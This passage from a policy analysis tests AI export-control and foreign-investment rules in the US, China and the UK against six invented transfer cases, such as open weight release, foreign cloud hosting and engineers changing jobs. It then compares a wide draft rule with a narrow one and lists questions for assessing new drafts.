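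Officials should also explain the problem to the company on the first day, in enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. They can delay a public explanation until the company has fixed the flaw, because publishing it sooner would help attackers. But within 30 days they should tell the public what kind of danger they found and why a milder remedy wouldn't have worked. Other developers could then check their own models for the same problem.

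Finally, an emergency order aimed at one company should either end or become a published rule for everyone in the same position. BIS has a procedure that partly does this. In January 2020, it used a temporary category to control AI software that automates the analysis of geospatial images. The control took effect at once, but it applied to every exporter, and BIS published a description of the software, so competitors could see whether their own products were covered. The control would have lapsed after a year, but BIS extended it.

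## Testing a draft rule on six transfers

A legislator can find many faults in a draft rule by applying it to a few specific cases before it takes effect. The six transfers below are invented. In each, a lawyer has to give advice in December 2026, before the parties sign or publish anything.

- Open release: a laboratory plans to publish the weights of a coding model with 800 billion parameters, which it trained with 3×10^25 FLOP.
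- Foreign cloud: a laboratory wants to install the closed weights of a model trained with 1.2×10^26 FLOP on 512 chips that it rents from a cloud company in Malaysia.
- Relocated start-up: a company that makes AI agents moved to Singapore in March 2026 and closed its original office, but still has 25 customers in its first country. An American company offers $400 million for it. Its agents run on a downloaded model trained with 6×10^24 FLOP, which the start-up trained further with 4×10^23.
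- Minority stake: a foreign venture fund offers a laboratory $30 million for 12% of its shares and a board seat. The laboratory's best model used about 8×10^24 FLOP.
- Four engineers: they leave the laboratory from the foreign cloud case for a rival abroad. They return their laptops and take no files, but they remember how they trained the model.
- API access: 2,000 foreign companies use that same model over the internet. The largest receives 10 million replies a month.

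The three laws apply to different parties, so some facts of the transfers change with the law. The laboratory or start-up began in China for the Chinese law and in Britain for the British law. The American outbound rule applies to Americans who invest in Chinese companies, so for that rule the laboratory or start-up began in China and the foreign party is American.

### What a lawyer can answer before signing

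| Does the law apply? | US outbound rule | China's draft list and registration duty | UK National Security and Investment Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | No | Unclear | Almost certainly not |
| Foreign cloud | No | Unclear | No, if the cloud company can't use the weights |
| Relocated start-up | Only if a Chinese shareholder keeps some shares | Unclear | Ministers can probably call it in |
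| Minority stake | Yes, as far as the fund can tell | No, unless technology comes with it | Ministers may be able to call it in |
| Four engineers | No | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
| API access | No | No | Almost certainly not |

The American answers are the clearest because the rule applies only to investments, and publishing a model, renting servers, hiring staff and buying a subscription aren't investments. The open release could still affect the laboratory's funding. If the laboratory reports its training compute with the model, American funds will learn that it has passed 10^25 FLOP and that they can't buy its shares.

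For the minority stake, the lawyer has to work out whether the fund must notify Treasury or can't invest at all. Suppose the laboratory's model has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took 7.9×10^24 operations, so the fund may invest but must notify Treasury. If reinforcement learning added more than about 26% to that total, the model would be over 10^25 operations and the purchase would be illegal. The lawyer can ask the laboratory for the total and get a contractual promise that it is true, but can't check it. The lawyer can much more easily check whether the laboratory is on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted companies. A listing would make an otherwise notifiable purchase illegal.

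The proposed ban isn't retroactive, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). The fund could therefore keep shares it buys in December, but might not be able to join the laboratory's next funding round. A convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, would be riskier. The current rule treats the conversion as a separate transaction, and if the new rule does too, the fund could be left with a loan it can't convert.

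The result for the relocated start-up is stranger. Suppose its founder, a Chinese citizen living in Singapore, owns 40% and other Chinese citizens own 15%. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) treats a company as Chinese if Chinese citizens own at least half of it, wherever they live, not counting those who are also American citizens or permanent residents. At 55%, the start-up counts as Chinese. However, the rule exempts a buyer who acquires every Chinese-held share, provided the company is no longer covered afterwards. If the American company buys the whole start-up, it doesn't have to notify Treasury. If it leaves the founder with 5% as a reason to stay, as buyers commonly do, it does have to.

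So the American rule exempts the kind of complete buyout that China reversed in the Manus case. A lawyer who reads only that rule would advise the client to buy out the founder completely, which might make Chinese officials more likely to object.

The start-up's status may also change. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the COINS Act extends the definition of a covered company to foreign persons "subject to the direction or control" of certain others, so share ownership alone may no longer determine whether the start-up is covered.

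In Britain, a buyer must file only when it passes 25% of the shares or votes, so the 12% stake doesn't need a filing. Ministers can still call in a smaller stake if it lets the investor materially influence the company's policy. A board seat might give it that influence, depending on who else sits on the board and how much the other directors rely on the investor's advice. The relocated start-up has closed its British office, so its buyer probably has no duty to file, but ministers can review the sale of a foreign company that supplies customers in Britain. In either case, the parties can notify the deal voluntarily and get an answer.

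The Act's provisions on assets, read literally, could also cover a person who downloads an open model or subscribes to a closed one. Ministers' published policy is to call in asset purchases rarely, so a lawyer can reasonably, but not with complete certainty, advise the client to go ahead.

The other three questions (who decides, by when, and whether officials can reverse the transfer) matter only where a law does or might apply.

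| Law and transfer | Who decides | By when | Can officials reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: minority stake, or start-up if the founder keeps 5% | The investor, unless Treasury disagrees | The investor files within 30 days after completion, and Treasury has no deadline | Only if the purchase was prohibited |
| China: open release | The laboratory, unless MOFCOM disagrees | Any registration must come first, and MOFCOM has no deadline | Not in practice |
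| China: foreign cloud | The laboratory, unless MOFCOM disagrees | Any registration must come first, and MOFCOM has no deadline | Unclear |
| China: relocated start-up | MOFCOM for technology, the NDRC's review office for ownership | Unclear | Yes, through investment review |
| UK: minority stake and relocated start-up | Ministers | 30 working days from accepting a filing, plus up to 75 for a detailed review | Not once cleared; otherwise for six months after they learn of it, and five years at most |

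A fund that notifies Treasury may receive only an electronic acknowledgement. Treasury can force a sale only if the purchase was prohibited, so the fund can keep its shares if the laboratory's compute figure is correct, but the acknowledgement doesn't protect it if the figure is wrong.

### Where no answer is possible

Most of the unclear answers are in the Chinese column. The coding model in the open release is below both the compute and the parameter thresholds, and nobody can rank a model that isn't public yet. But a good coding model might fall under either of the draft's two cyber entries. If it falls under the restricted entry, on finding software flaws, MOFCOM intends to license the open release automatically, but if it falls under the banned entry, on generating malicious code, the laboratory can't release it. Once the file is online, the technology is in the public domain and the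 list no longer applies to it. The lawyer therefore needs the officials' view before the release, but the draft doesn't require them to give one.

The model in the foreign cloud case clearly exceeds the list's compute threshold, but it is unclear whether the laboratory's act requires registration. A laboratory that puts its own weights on a rented server hasn't sold or licensed them or changed owners, so it meets none of the specific registration triggers in the commerce ministry's (商务部) announcement. If a Malaysian subsidiary runs the server, the laboratory has probably licensed the model to it and so must register. If the laboratory's staff in Hangzhou run the server remotely, nobody abroad has received a licence. The ministry presumably wants to know about both arrangements, since the draft list treats deployment abroad as an export, but its triggers clearly cover only the first.

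The laboratory also can't tell whether it will qualify for an automatic licence later. MOFCOM promises one for computing centres abroad that Chinese companies build and run themselves. Rented space in a Malaysian company's data centre doesn't fit that description. A large company that can afford its own building would get its licence almost immediately, while a smaller one that rents 512 chips might have to wait for a full review.

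The duty to register a change of control covers technology in China, and the relocated start-up moved its code out seven months before the duty began. If an old test server in Hangzhou still holds a copy, the parties should register. If not, they probably have nothing to register, but the sale could still face the separate investment review that undid Meta's purchase of Manus. No lawyer can say whether a closed office and 25 remaining customers are enough of a connection to China for that review to apply.

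The four engineers probably have nothing to register, because they don't own or license any technology. But their lawyer can't tell them how much of what they remember counts as a listed training method and how much as general skill.

A legislator could fix several of these gaps with a sentence each. For example, the ministry could add "installs on a server abroad" to its triggers, or confirm that the two cyber entries cover only purpose-built tools. The American uncertainty about compute and the British uncertainty about influence are harder to remove, because the facts are hidden or a matter of degree.

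### A wide rule and a narrow rule

The choices described so far can produce very different laws. Both model rules below count the compute used for any earlier model a developer built on.

The wide rule:

1. A company must file with the ministry before it sends abroad, or gives a foreign person at home, the weights, source code or training methods of a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Publishing them counts as sending them abroad.
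2. A company with such a model must also file before a foreign investor acquires 10% of its shares or a board seat, and before a foreign customer receives more than a million of the model's replies in a month.
3. A foreign company must file before the fourth engineer it hires from one laboratory within 12 months starts work.
4. A company that moves abroad remains subject to this rule for two years.
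5. The parties must wait 30 days, which the ministry can extend to 90. It can block a transfer, attach conditions or reverse it later.

The narrow rule:

1. A company needs a licence before it gives a foreign person the unpublished weights or training methods of a model that used more than 10^25 FLOP (10^24 for mainly biological data) and reaches a danger score on a test the ministry has published.
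2. Publishing such weights, or selling control of a company that holds them, also requires a licence.
3. Weights on a foreign server are exempt while only the developer can decrypt them. Hosted access is exempt, and so are engineers who change jobs without taking files.
4. A company that moves abroad remains subject to this rule for two years.
5. If the ministry doesn't decide within 60 days, the transfer may go ahead. The ministry can't reverse a transfer that the parties disclosed truthfully.

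| Transfer | Wide rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | File and wait | Test the model, then publish at once if it scores below the limit |
| Foreign cloud | File and wait | Exempt if the cloud company can't decrypt the weights |
| Relocated start-up | File and wait | Exempt: its model used 6.4×10^24 FLOP in total |
| Minority stake | File and wait | Exempt: the model is too small and the fund doesn't gain control |
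| Four engineers | The new employer files and waits | Exempt |
| API access | File for the largest customer, and any other above a million replies | Exempt |

A lawyer can answer nearly every question under the wide rule because almost all of its tests use numbers the parties know. In all six cases, the parties must file. But the lawyer can't tell them whether the ministry will approve the transfer, because the rule doesn't list grounds for refusal, and no one can promise that an approval will last.

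The wide rule would also cover many harmless cases. A million replies a month is about 23 a minute, which a large bank's customer-service chatbot could easily reach. If a laboratory loses an average of six engineers a year to one foreign company by coincidence, at least four will leave in about 85% of years. In a country with 60 such laboratories, about 51 would trigger a hiring review each year even though nobody had organised the moves.

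Most of this burden would fall on people with little money or legal help. A start-up could use up three months' cash while it waited for an investment. The fourth engineer to leave would wait up to three months to start work, while the first three had already started. The rule would still miss a company that hires three engineers a year, or anyone who copies a model by spreading requests over many accounts. Officials busy with filings about chatbots might also overlook a filing about a dangerous transfer.

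Under the narrow rule, five of the six transfers could go ahead immediately, and the sixth would depend on the result of a test. The burden would fall mainly on a few leading developers, which can afford lawyers. They would have to run the tests and, if they rented servers abroad, pay for processors that keep the weights encrypted. The government would need fewer people to process forms but more who understood the models, because a badly designed test would undermine the rule.

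The narrow rule's most serious omission is that it doesn't cover the four engineers. If their model reached the danger score, their old employer would need a licence to email its training method to the rival, but the engineers could explain much of it from memory in their first week. Trade secret law might deter them, but the employer would have to find out and sue to enforce it. The largest API customer could also use its 10 million replies a month to train a competing model. And the start-up's sale is exempt partly by luck. If it had started with a downloaded model trained with 9.7×10^24 FLOP, its total would have been just over 10^25, and it would have had to take the test before selling much the same product.

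A government has good reason to prefer the narrow rule if it expects the next harmful transfer to be a file or the sale of a leading laboratory. If it expects a team or a series of small stakes instead, the narrow rule would be nearly useless, but before adopting the wide rule it would need evidence that officials could pick out the dangerous cases from the filings. These six transfers can't settle the choice, because nobody knows how often each kind happens or how much harm it does.

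### Questions for reading a draft rule

Anyone with a new draft can run the same six transfers through it, changing one fact at a time, and then ask:

- Can the developer measure the technology on the day it signs, using a test that someone else would score the same way?
- Does the rule judge the technology at training, signing or delivery? What happens if a model crosses the threshold in between?
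- Does every technology on the list have a matching act that triggers the duty, including installation on a server the developer rents?
- Does the person who has to file know the necessary facts, or do they have to rely on someone with a reason to hide them?
- Would the answer change if the founder kept 5%, if a subsidiary ran the server, or if a fourth engineer resigned?
- On what date does a company that has moved abroad stop being subject to the rule?
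- Can the parties get a binding answer before they sign, and how much does it cost a company with six months of cash?
- What happens if officials miss their deadline? Which events stop the clock?
- After an honest filing, who can still reverse the transfer, under which other law, and until when?
- Would a step that satisfies this rule, such as buying out every local shareholder, cause trouble under another country's rule?
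- How many filings will arrive in an ordinary year, and how many people will read them?
- Which transfer that the drafters were worried about could still go ahead, and how easily could a company rearrange its deal to look like that one?
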